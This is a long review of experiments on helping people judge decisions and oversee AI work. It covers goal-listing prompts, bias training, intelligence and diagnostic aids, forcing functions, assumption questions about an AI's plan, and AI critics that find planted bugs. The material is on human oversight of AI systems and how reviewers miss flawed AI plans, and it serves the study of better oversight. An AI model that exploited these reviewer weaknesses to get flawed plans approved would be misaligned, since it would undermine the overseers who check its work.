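| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.9 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.6 | 81% |

The warning made the largest difference. Without it, most students decided their list was complete, and a reviewer would probably do the same if a form asked "Anything else?" Higher targets produced more goals, but the headings added little to the warning's effect.

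The students rated the added goals as highly as their first ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had been warned that the goals people miss are just as important. In a smaller experiment without such a warning, 16 of 20 doctoral students added goals for their dissertations under a set of headings, and those 16 rated the added goals nearly as highly as their first ones.

These results are consistent with the advice not to demand ten alternatives, because someone choosing an internship has a dozen or more goals, whereas there may be only two or three sensible ways to clean up a database. Students asked for nine more goals also stopped at about five, so the target prompted them to list more without forcing them to invent the rest. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the first list.

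Giving people examples at the start worked less well. In an experiment with 158 business students, some saw four sample goals at the top of the page. They later recognised, on average, 10.8 goals they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. Psychologists have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. The four samples, which included "school reputation" and "school ranking", may also have kept students thinking about prestige. Some of the difference could also come from how the goals were counted, if students didn't claim the printed examples as their own goals.

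Bond and colleagues therefore recommend that people write down their own goals before consulting a ready-made list. The list is still useful because, even after the most successful prompts, students recognised many goals on it that they hadn't thought of.

### What would count as a better choice

None of these experiments shows that anybody chose better. Frederick and colleagues point out that their reminders steer people away from the more expensive, higher-quality product, which people rarely regret buying. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgetting goals leads to worse decisions. These choices have no correct answer, so researchers need some other standard for judging them.

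One is consistency, because if a person makes the same choice however the question is worded, the wording can't be responsible for it. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows how to infer the preferences of people who choose consistently. In the DVD experiment, if the reminder never makes anyone keener to buy, then 55% of students would buy with either wording, 25% would refuse with either, and the other 20% would buy only without the reminder. Of the consistent students, 69% (55 out of 80) want the DVD.

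The method doesn't show what the other 20% want, although they are the only people whose choice the reminder changed. It could also go wrong if the reminder makes some people keener, as it seemed to do with the older Swedes. Consistent answers can also come from ignorance, since a reviewer who has never heard of the tax rule may approve the deletions however the form words the question.

Researchers can also ask people which choice they stand by after reflection. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as the well-known rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider if their choices broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, which is good evidence that they had made a mistake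 by their own standards. A company could do something similar by showing reviewers where their verdicts conflict with goals they wrote down earlier.

But people may also change their answer because they can tell which one the researcher prefers. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says such methods involve some "education" or "preaching", and notes that people may break a rule on purpose because they think that's reasonable.

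Satisfaction with a choice is less reliable still, because a prompt can change it directly. Greenberg and Spiller (2016), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect Attenuates the Effect of Choices on Preferences*, found that people later rated the chosen and rejected options further apart if they had seen both clearly when choosing. A reviewer who turned down the archive might therefore think less of it afterwards than one who never saw it, and feel surer of having chosen well, even if archiving would have been better. A lack of regret isn't much better evidence, since people may never find out what they gave up.

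The third standard is what happens afterwards. A company can count lost records and wrongly sent emails, whereas nobody can measure whether a student should have bought a DVD. Only this standard can reveal a mistake the reviewer would never recognise. It requires many plans, because a bad plan sometimes turns out well, and someone has to decide which outcomes count.

### A different form for the database plan

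The form for the database clean-up could apply both sets of findings. Before opening the agent's plan, the reviewer writes down what the clean-up should achieve and what it must not damage. The form then warns that people usually forget about half of their goals and asks for as many again. Only after that does it show the company's own list, which colleagues from several departments have put together. The reviewer then chooses among three options instead of two:

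- Approve this plan, which merges duplicates and deletes inactive customers.
- Approve the smaller version, which merges duplicates but moves inactive customers to an archive.
- Do nothing, which keeps every record but leaves the duplicates in place.

Each description includes something the option gives up or leaves undone. The reminders in the shopping experiments mentioned only the benefit of not buying, and a form that described only the dangers of approval could similarly make reviewers stricter.

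The middle option, a smaller version of the full plan, needs the most care. If the agent writes it, the option might be so poor that the full plan looks good by comparison. Reviewers might also choose it just because it feels like a safe compromise, much as the number of boxes on a form can shift people's estimates.

The company could check for this by running both versions on copies of the database and comparing the results with an unchanged copy. The reviewer's goals would determine what to count, such as remaining duplicates, missing sales records and lost email refusals. Before it sees the results, the company should also decide how many remaining duplicates are as bad as one lost refusal, since the goals don't settle that.

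## Meta-analyses and trials with physicians and intelligence analysts

Most of the experiments so far tested students or online volunteers on a single task. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, can show whether attempts to reduce bias usually work. Trials with physicians and intelligence analysts can test whether such attempts still work with people who judge evidence for a living.

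### Averages over many experiments

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of lessons meant to make students less biased. The trials had 10,941 participants and measured 383 effects. The average effect was g = 0.26, based on 160 of these effects from 41 studies.

Here g is the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the spread of scores within a group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, a g of 0.26 means the curves overlap by about 90%. A randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one 57% of the time, where 50% would mean the lessons had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for g, 0.14 to 0.39, corresponds to a range of 54% to 61%.

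Even this may be too generous, because Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning here flaws in design or reporting that could distort the results. They also saw some risk of publication bias.

According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a statement about the research, practice with quick feedback reduced bias more than explanations did. Overconfidence was fairly easy to reduce, and lessons that covered several biases worked best. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account by members of the team, adds that there was hardly any change in confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. That is discouraging for oversight, because a reviewer who likes a plan is prone to this bias. But these findings come mostly from comparing different studies. Games may have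 worked better than lectures partly because the game studies used tests that resembled the games.

It is also unclear how long the benefits last or whether they carry over to real decisions. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found only 12 studies that had tested people at least two weeks after training or had observed their behavior in realistic situations unlike the training. All 12 tested whether the effects lasted, and most of those that used games found that they did. Only one tested behavior in a new situation. It found signs of improvement, but Korteling and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

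Other reviewers have counted successes instead of averaging effects. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (Ludolph and Schulz, 2018) found that 60 of 87 studies were at least partly successful. A count can be high even when every effect is tiny, so this result isn't necessarily stronger than a g of 0.26. The count also depends on what qualifies as a success, since a study that improves one of four measured outcomes could be called partly successful. An earlier version of the review, *Debiasing Medical Judgments and Decision-Making* (Ludolph and Schulz, 2016), found that 27 of 67 experiments succeeded completely and 17 partly.

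Counting successes and failures can also make a lesson that works look ineffective. If a lesson has a true effect of 0.26 and researchers test it on two groups of 50 people, they have only about a one-in-four chance of getting a statistically significant result, so most such experiments would count as failures.

The health studies also provide little evidence about experts, because only 13 of the 87 tried to improve the judgments of health professionals. The other 74 dealt with the general public.

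A company that wants less biased reviewers could train them or redesign what they see when they decide. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) calls the first approach debiasing and the second choice architecture. The paper reviews 100 experiments, of which 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 combined them. Both approaches reduced many kinds of bias, but none of the experiments compared one with the other.

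The experiments on choice architecture were larger (2,254 participants on average, compared with 232), and more of them took place in the field (22 of 62, compared with 5 of 32). But choice architecture, as Fasolo and colleagues define it, needs a designer who already knows which option is less biased and can make it easier to choose. That can work for a pension scheme, where the designer may know that most employees save too little. The company with the database doesn't know in advance whether the agent's plan is sound, so it can't make the right verdict the default. It can only help the reviewer think. Fasolo and colleagues class questions that do this, such as consider-the-opposite, as debiasing, even though a designer could print them on a form.

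Averages also mix different kinds of results. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, gives the example of a meta-analysis of attempts to correct false beliefs about science. Its average effect was close to zero (d = 0.11, where d is nearly the same measure as g). Some results measured how far people had corrected a false belief (average 0.48) and others measured how much of it remained (average −0.39), so combining them hid the partial correction. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses five, and averages the five pounds lost with the five still to go. He doesn't trust the 0.48 either, because it averages very different experiments.

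The average of 0.26 for lessons has a milder form of this problem. It combines different lessons about different biases, so perhaps no single lesson has an effect of that size. The lessons also taught people in advance, whereas a question on an approval form appears at the moment of judgment. A designer can't tell from this average what adding one question would do. The meta-analysis of opportunity-cost reminders is more useful because its experiments all tested much the same prompt.

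### From a semester's course to a one-minute question

Individual trials show how much effects can vary. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers in Pittsburgh a single training session, either a video of about 30 minutes or a computer game of about an hour. In the first game, players search for a missing neighbor and make decisions that can reveal a bias, such as choosing how to test a suspicion. After each level, they learn how biased they were and get more practice. The table shows how far average bias scores fell from their level before training.

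| | Straight after training | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

Everyone received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from practice at taking the tests. The evidence that the game worked better than the video is stronger, because Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two. They suggest that the game worked better because it provided feedback and practice, though the game also took twice as long.

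Confirmation bias fell in this study, unlike in most of the trials that Swaryandini and colleagues reviewed. In the group that played the game, it fell by 1.09 standard deviations straight after training and was still 0.58 lower two months later. The improvement extended to forms of the bias that the game hadn't taught.

In both experiments, people who had just watched the video recognised biases better than people who had just played the game, but showed more bias themselves. A company that chose between the two by quizzing reviewers about biases would have picked the video, which was the less effective training.

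Similar training may work on professionals. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave 40 minutes of such training to analysts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government. The 56 who completed the tests made up more than half of the country's national risk analysts. They started with less confirmation bias than 116 master's students, and both groups improved by about the same amount. Again, the study had no untrained comparison group. Even after training, the analysts' average scores were above 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no biased answers) to 1 (all answers biased).

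The analysts and students also rated how biased they were compared with other people. These ratings were unrelated to their confirmation bias scores, so a company probably can't rely on reviewers to know when they need help.

Neither of these studies measured whether people's judgments about the world became more accurate. The best evidence on that comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training consistently improved forecasts of world events by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. They used the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. In its simplest form, someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If untrained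 forecasters averaged 0.20, trained ones would average between about 0.18 and 0.19, which is a small gain but one measured against actual events.

A much longer course produced larger effects and some of the best evidence that training can improve discrimination instead of just making people stricter. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 university students who took a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 who took other philosophy classes. The class taught five rules, including not to ignore opportunity costs. Students first agreed to each rule in an easy case, such as someone who finds $5 in one of three envelopes and takes it without looking in the other two. For the rest of the semester, they practised spotting harder cases where the rule applied.

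At the start and end of the semester, all the students read arguments and rated how strongly the facts in each one supported its conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). One argument ignored opportunity costs. Another recommended a course of action without breaking any of the rules.

| | Argument that ignored opportunity costs | Sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking class, start | 5.38 | 6.10 |
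| Critical thinking class, end | 2.24 | 5.88 |
| Other classes, start | 5.38 | 6.17 |
| Other classes, end | 5.65 | 6.12 |

The class made students much harsher on the faulty argument but hardly changed their view of the sound one. Sixteen months later, 94 of the students rated new examples. Those who had taken the class rated the faulty argument 2.32, compared with 4.95 among those who hadn't. They also rated the sound argument somewhat lower (5.57 compared with 6.27), so they may have become slightly too suspicious.

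The students chose their own classes, and one of the researchers taught the critical thinking class and helped run the tests. Each test had only one question per rule, in a format familiar from the class. But even if the effect is smaller than it looks, the tests included sound arguments as a check. Few other studies of training do this, and a company could easily copy it.

At the other extreme, *Debiasing in a Minute or Less, or Too Good to Be True?* (2019) describes three online experiments, each with about 500 people, on prompts that need no training. Participants saw a problem and then, just above the possible answers, "How certain am I?", "Why?", both questions, a prompt to pause, or nothing.

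In one problem, a university uses software that flags every plagiarised essay but also 5% of honest ones. Only one student in a thousand plagiarises, and the software has flagged John's essay. John is probably innocent, because the software flags about 50 honest essays for every plagiarised one. Only about 30% of participants chose that answer. An overseer who receives warnings from an automatic monitor faces the same kind of problem.

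The two questions together did slight harm in one experiment and didn't reliably help in the others. "How certain am I?" gave the worst results in two experiments. "Why?" gave the best results in two, though the improvement was clear in only one of them. The participants earned €0.15 each, took about a minute and didn't have to answer the prompt, so many may have ignored it. The experiments are therefore a poor test of whether thinking about "Why?" helps, but a fairly realistic test of printing it on a form, since reviewers with forty plans to get through might ignore it as well.

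### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have made prompts part of analysts' work. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a 2004 US law required them to use structured techniques. CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too early.

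An analyst using ACH draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. For the duplicates in the customer database, the columns might be a faulty import, staff entering customers twice, and a fault in the link to the billing system. In each cell, the analyst rates how well the evidence fits the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well and adds up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is supposed to be the most likely.

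Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, criticise the last step. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support the import explanation and one strongly contradicts it, which gives it a score of −2. Hardly any evidence supports the billing explanation, but only one piece contradicts it, and only weakly, so it scores −1 and ranks higher. Counting only the evidence against a hypothesis makes sense if a single contradiction can refute it, as one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but few explanations of a particular event can be refuted that easily.

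A US government handbook from 2009 calls ACH "highly effective" when there is a lot of data to evaluate, and a British handbook recommends it as a way to consider all the evidence as objectively as possible. Coulthart concluded in a 2017 review that it was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues object that the US handbook cites no evidence, and that earlier experiments were small and rarely measured accuracy. In one of those experiments, with 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts.

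Mandel and colleagues therefore tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of about 14 months' experience. A random half trained in ACH for half a day and had to use it. The others could work as they liked. The analysts read about a captured man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. They learned each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had.

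Unlike most intelligence problems, this one had an answer the researchers could calculate. The man had a 46% chance of being a Conda, 31% of being a Dengo, 15% of being a Bango and 8% of being an Acanda. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work from the same experiment to see how the analysts reached their conclusions.

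| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method made the analysts more thorough with the evidence they had, but no better at finding the answer. Their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the analysts without ACH. One likely reason is that ACH has no step for considering how common each possibility is to begin with. As the third row shows, the Acanda make up only 5% of the population and the Conda 30%. An analyst who did the calculation correctly but treated all the tribes as equally large would rank the least likely tribe first, with the Acanda at 36% and the Conda at 33%.

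An overseer could make the same mistake with the duplicates. If nine out of ten past cases came from staff entering customers twice, the overseer should give that a lot of weight, but it doesn't fit naturally into a table of clues about this case. A form could include a separate question about past cases, which the reviewer answers before looking at the agent's evidence.

The analysts also found the method hard to follow. Of the 25 who used it, 24 applied the rating scale inconsistently, and only 5 based their conclusion solely on evidence against the hypotheses, as ACH requires. Most of the rest counted supporting evidence too. Evidence that the method works elsewhere is still missing, though it is fair to object that half a day's training is too little and that real cases don't come with exact percentages.

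The experiment did not test whether ACH helps people think of more hypotheses, which may be its main benefit for people with a narrow view of a problem. The scenario named the four tribes, so nobody had to think of a hypothesis, and all 25 analysts without ACH identified all four. The reviewer investigating the duplicates has no such list, and may benefit just from having to fill in more than one column.

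A statistical correction worked much better than the method. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes often failed to add up to 100%, as support theory would predict. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to total 100%, then averaged them across several analysts. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61%. A company could do this with several reviewers' risk estimates without asking them to think differently. As with raters' comparisons, though, averaging would not help with a danger that everyone had missed.

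### Diagnosing patients

The case of the young woman in Redelmeier and colleagues' experiment had no correct diagnosis, but many medical experiments use cases that have one, which lets researchers measure whether a prompt makes doctors more accurate.

One such prompt is guided reflection. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any findings that should be there but aren't. The doctor then does the same for other possible diagnoses before choosing one. This resembles ACH, except that supporting evidence counts and the doctor has to come up with the alternatives. *Interventions to Improve Diagnostic Decision Making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) combined experiments on guided reflection and found that it improved diagnostic accuracy.

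*Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy of Cognitive Reasoning Tools for the Workplace Setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) looked more broadly at checklists, reflection guides and similar aids that medical staff could use at work. The review found 29 studies with 2,732 participants. After three studies in which people had trained with the tool beforehand were removed, the average effect was g = 0.20. That means a randomly chosen person with a tool would be more accurate than one without it about 56% of the time. This effect is slightly smaller than the average for lessons about bias, but it is more relevant to approval forms because it measures the accuracy of people who had the tool in front of them. However, it combines quite different tools, including some that ask people to think of possibilities and some that supply them.

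*Differential Diagnosis Checklists Reduce Diagnostic Error Differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested these two kinds of tool separately. Ninety advanced medical students diagnosed six simulated patients. Some students only had to give a final diagnosis. Others had to write down every diagnosis they considered. The rest did the same but also received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the correct one for half of their patients.

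Students who only gave a final diagnosis were right 49% of the time. Those given a list of possible diagnoses were right 75% of the time when it included the correct one, but only 43% when it didn't. A list that included the correct diagnosis also helped more than asking students to write down their own ideas. So the benefit came mainly from what was on the list, and making students consider alternatives did not help as much.

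The drop from 49% to 43% could easily be chance. If it is real, students given a list that contains the answer in a share p of cases will be right 75p + 43(1 − p) per cent of the time. This exceeds 49% when p is above about 0.19, which gives a rough threshold for when a list is worthwhile. A list of common database failures would probably be well above that threshold for routine clean-ups, but might fall below it for a new kind of agent whose mistakes nobody has seen yet. In that case, the reviewer would also lose time, because students with a list took longer over each patient whether or not it contained the answer.

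All the simulated patients were ill, so the experiment couldn't show whether a list also causes false alarms, such as diagnosing a disease in a healthy person.

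## Experiments with people reviewing AI outputs and plans

The medical students had to find a diagnosis themselves, whereas an overseer usually starts with an AI system's answer and can save effort by accepting it. Researchers have tried to counter this with another idea from medicine, the cognitive forcing function, which is a step that people must think through before proceeding. For instance, a hospital might require doctors to rule out one alternative before recording a diagnosis.

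### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the right ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

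Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. These three requirements were the forcing functions. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
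| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion in 64% of answers if they saw it immediately, and in 48% if there was a forcing function. The forcing function reduced overreliance, but people who had no AI did even better on these meals.

The forcing functions also made no clear difference to accuracy over all the meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when it was right, people with a forcing function were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. This rough calculation suggests that the forcing functions made people a little more suspicious of good advice as well as bad. If the AI had made fewer mistakes, the forcing functions might have lowered overall accuracy.

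This experiment provides only limited evidence that people dislike the interfaces that protect them, though researchers often cite it for that claim. Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't clearly trust the AI less, and they were about as willing to use it again. The evidence for the claim is mainly correlational. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, but this might be because trusting people follow bad advice whatever the interface looks like.

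Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing functions mostly help people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, these people improved more than others at getting the whole task right, including the replacement. But on the simpler measure in the table, the two groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy thinking hard and from 9% to 26% for the others.

All three forcing functions changed the timing of the AI's answer. None of them included a question about why the answer might be wrong, although later papers sometimes describe the experiment as if they did.

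### Asking about a plan's assumptions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most similar to the review of the database plan, comparing two questions about an AI's plan. They recruited 214 people online, mostly in Britain, to review an AI's work on five writing tasks. For each task, participants read the instructions and source material, then saw a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. GPT-4o had written both in advance, so everyone saw the same plan and draft.

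Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which the draft repeated:

- A report on customers' reviews of an app was supposed to guide product strategy, but one step of the plan was to emphasise the positive comments, even though many reviews were negative.
- A summary of a council meeting was supposed to give the mayor a list of action items, but the plan had no step for them.
- A museum wanted only the new findings from an article about when Anne Frank died, but the plan added steps on the article's themes and on the symbolic importance of her diary.

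The other two tasks, a library notice and a persuasive essay, had no planted error, so the researchers could measure false alarms as well as missed errors.

Participants first rated how close the plan and draft were to being ready. One group then chose a step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed, picking from two suggested answers or writing their own. A second group chose the most critical step and typed what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked that feedback against the planted errors.

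Overreliance was highest with the "what if" question and lowest with the "assumptions" question (χ² = 10.25, corrected p = 0.008, V = 0.19). V measures the strength of a relationship from 0 to 1. With groups of this size, a V of 0.19 means the two rates differed by at most about 19 percentage points. Underreliance was also lowest with the "assumptions" question, though none of the differences in underreliance was statistically significant. The advantage over "what if" therefore doesn't seem to come from people simply being stricter with the AI, which would have increased underreliance.

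Neither the "assumptions" question nor the "what if" question gave results that differed significantly from having no question. Ghosh and colleagues write that the "assumptions" question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the clear evidence is only that it did better than "what if". The "assumptions" question may have helped, the "what if" question may have done harm, or both. A company can't tell from this result whether to add any question to its form.

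Even the difference between the two questions is less certain than p = 0.008 suggests. The test treats every answer as independent, but each person reviewed three flawed plans, and someone who reads carefully will probably do better on all of them. Some people also dropped out, leaving 45 who finished with the "assumptions" question and 60 who finished with no question. If the dropouts were the less careful readers, the "assumptions" question would look more effective than it is. But 59 people finished with both questions, so the extra work doesn't seem to have made people drop out.

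Participants' helpfulness ratings for the two single questions did not differ significantly, although Ghosh and colleagues say that participants found "what if" more helpful even though it worked less well. The group that answered both questions rated its prompts clearly higher. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each question, six liked "assumptions" best and four preferred "what if". The ratings still give a reason not to choose prompts by popularity, because answering both questions felt more helpful than answering one but didn't clearly reduce mistakes.

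### Adjusted figures that point the other way

Ghosh and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that allows for several answers from the same person, differences between tasks, and participants' traits. This should have dealt with the problem of independence, but the result seems to contradict the main one. According to the model, the odds of an accurate answer were 0.45 times as high with the "assumptions" question as with no question (p = 0.002), so the question made people much less accurate.

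The most likely explanation is a coding mistake. The model is supposed to count a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. If somebody entered the data the other way round, every reported accuracy is an error rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives the true accuracy.

| Question | Rank for accuracy in the raw results | Adjusted accuracy, as reported | Adjusted accuracy, if the coding is reversed |
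|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

Several clues support this explanation. The reported order of the four groups is the exact reverse of their order in the raw results. The tasks are reversed too, since participants were less accurate on the three flawed plans in the raw results but more accurate on them in the model. Open-minded people are also less accurate in the model, which would be odd. In the appendix that describes the model, the researchers interpret the low figure for "assumptions" as fewer mistakes, which is correct only if the model counts mistakes. But in a summary a few paragraphs later, they describe this group as the least accurate.

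With the coding reversed, the model would favour the "assumptions" question more strongly than the raw results do. The odds of a correct answer would be about 2.2 times as high as with no question (1 divided by 0.45). But the appendix also gives p = 0.33 for a direct comparison of the same two groups. Even though that comparison is corrected for multiple testing, its result is hard to reconcile with the model's p = 0.002. Until someone reanalyses the data, the raw results offer some evidence that "assumptions" works better than "what if", but it is unclear whether it works better than no question.

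### Hints, effort and the wrong consequence

The two questions also differed in more than the kind of thinking they asked for. GPT-4o wrote the suggested answers to the "assumptions" question, and some of them came close to naming the planted error. In the council task, one suggested assumption was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness." Anyone who had read the instructions and then saw this could hardly miss that the action items were absent. In the app task, the suggestions for the faulty step contrasted highlighting positives with presenting a balanced view. Participants had to examine only one step, but on average they looked at several.

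People with the "what if" question had no such hints and had to type an answer, although they could write "No impact". So the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking about assumptions from the effects of reading a useful hint and having less to do. Someone who struggles to think of a consequence may also conclude that there isn't one, though the evidence for this effect is doubtful.

Hints may not be the whole explanation, because the group that answered both questions saw the same suggestions, yet its overreliance wasn't clearly lower than that of the "what if" group. The second question may have led those participants to examine fewer steps or distracted them from what they had just noticed.

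The "what if" question was also badly suited to the planted errors. It first asked for the most critical step, but people can't pick a step that is missing from the plan, and the unnecessary steps in the museum plan were the least critical ones. It then asked what would happen if the chosen step failed. In the app task, the harm came from the AI carrying out the plan successfully. Similarly, deleting inactive customers in the database plan causes trouble if the deletion works. A better consequence prompt would ask what will happen if the agent carries out the plan exactly as written, but this experiment didn't test such a prompt.

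A fairer comparison would use four groups. Two would answer a question about assumptions, and two would answer a question about consequences. In each pair, one group would choose from suggested answers and the other would type its own. The suggestions should come from a model that doesn't know where the errors are. A fifth group with no question would show whether answering one is worth a reviewer's time.

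### Critiques written by a model

If hints accounted for most of the benefit, a company might do better to ask a model for objections directly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. People looking for flaws in a summary found about 50% more when they could see a model's critiques. They also spotted the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead them.

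Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came directly from the model. They used about as many of its critiques as unassisted people found flaws, so if the total rose by only half, they must have contributed about half as many flaws of their own as unassisted people did. This is partly sensible, since nobody needs to write down a flaw that is already listed. But they may also have searched less once they had something to report.

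McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a model called CriticGPT on computer code. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and about 50 minutes for each example. CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than they did. Reviewers who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

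They did this mainly by deleting some of the model's comments and keeping others, and less often by adding their own. So a person working with a critic may be good at removing false alarms but not much better than the critic alone at finding bugs. McAleese and colleagues ran these tests on code with known bugs, so the results don't show how often an imaginary bug would lead somebody to reject sound code.

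AI critics have improved since then, but false alarms remain a problem. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists judged criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from people and others from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The model scored 60.0% on a measure that combined correctness, importance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best human review, but its individual criticisms were less often correct. Reviews by AI systems also overlapped with one another much more than reviews by people did, so a second AI critic may add less than a second person.

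A shared critique could also make human reviewers' judgments more alike. In a test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but reviewers who start from the same critique may share its mistakes, and averaging their ratings wouldn't remove them.

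Researchers have also built tools that show people who design AI products a list of possible harms. Farsight shows developers these harms while they write instructions for a model, and AHA! generates short descriptions of how a system could hurt different groups. Such a list may remind developers of people they had forgotten. But a developer at an early stage has time to investigate a long list, while an approver has to decide which harms are likely enough to stop a particular plan. As with the reasons in a premortem, a longer list of harms wouldn't show that a tool improves approvals.

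### What critics and reviewers both miss

AI critics seem to have trouble with omissions, which are also the main problem with narrow framing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

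Seven errors are too few to show how much harder omissions are to catch, and Litvak didn't count false alarms. If the 93 correct warnings came with a thousand wrong ones, few reviewers would read them all. The combined result is still useful because it shows that different systems caught different errors, even if AI reviews overlap more than human ones.

People may have the same weakness. In an experiment in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 51% of the false positives, in which the system reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, in which it missed something that was. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. Their discrimination (d′) was therefore about 1.13, slightly worse than that of the invented reviewer who had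 no prompt.

The experts could also revise their own ratings of the videos. They revised 21% of them when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct, so they didn't simply adopt the AI's ratings. But the similar percentages mean that noticing an error and changing one's own judgment are separate steps. An approval form that records only the final verdict would miss some of the reviewers' doubts.

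For the database plan, a critic is more likely to notice a badly worded merge rule than a missing backup. A company could expose some omissions by giving the critic the list of goals from several departments and asking which step of the plan deals with each one. If no step mentions the tax records, the critic will have no step to name for that goal. In the council task, the same check would have revealed the missing action items, because the instructions required them. It wouldn't help with a goal that nobody had written down.

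### Evidence and explanations

A model can also help by explaining its answer or showing the evidence behind it, without criticising anything. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations in an experiment with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims that fact-checkers had investigated, each with an AI's verdict and stated certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and everyone could open the two documents the AI had relied on.

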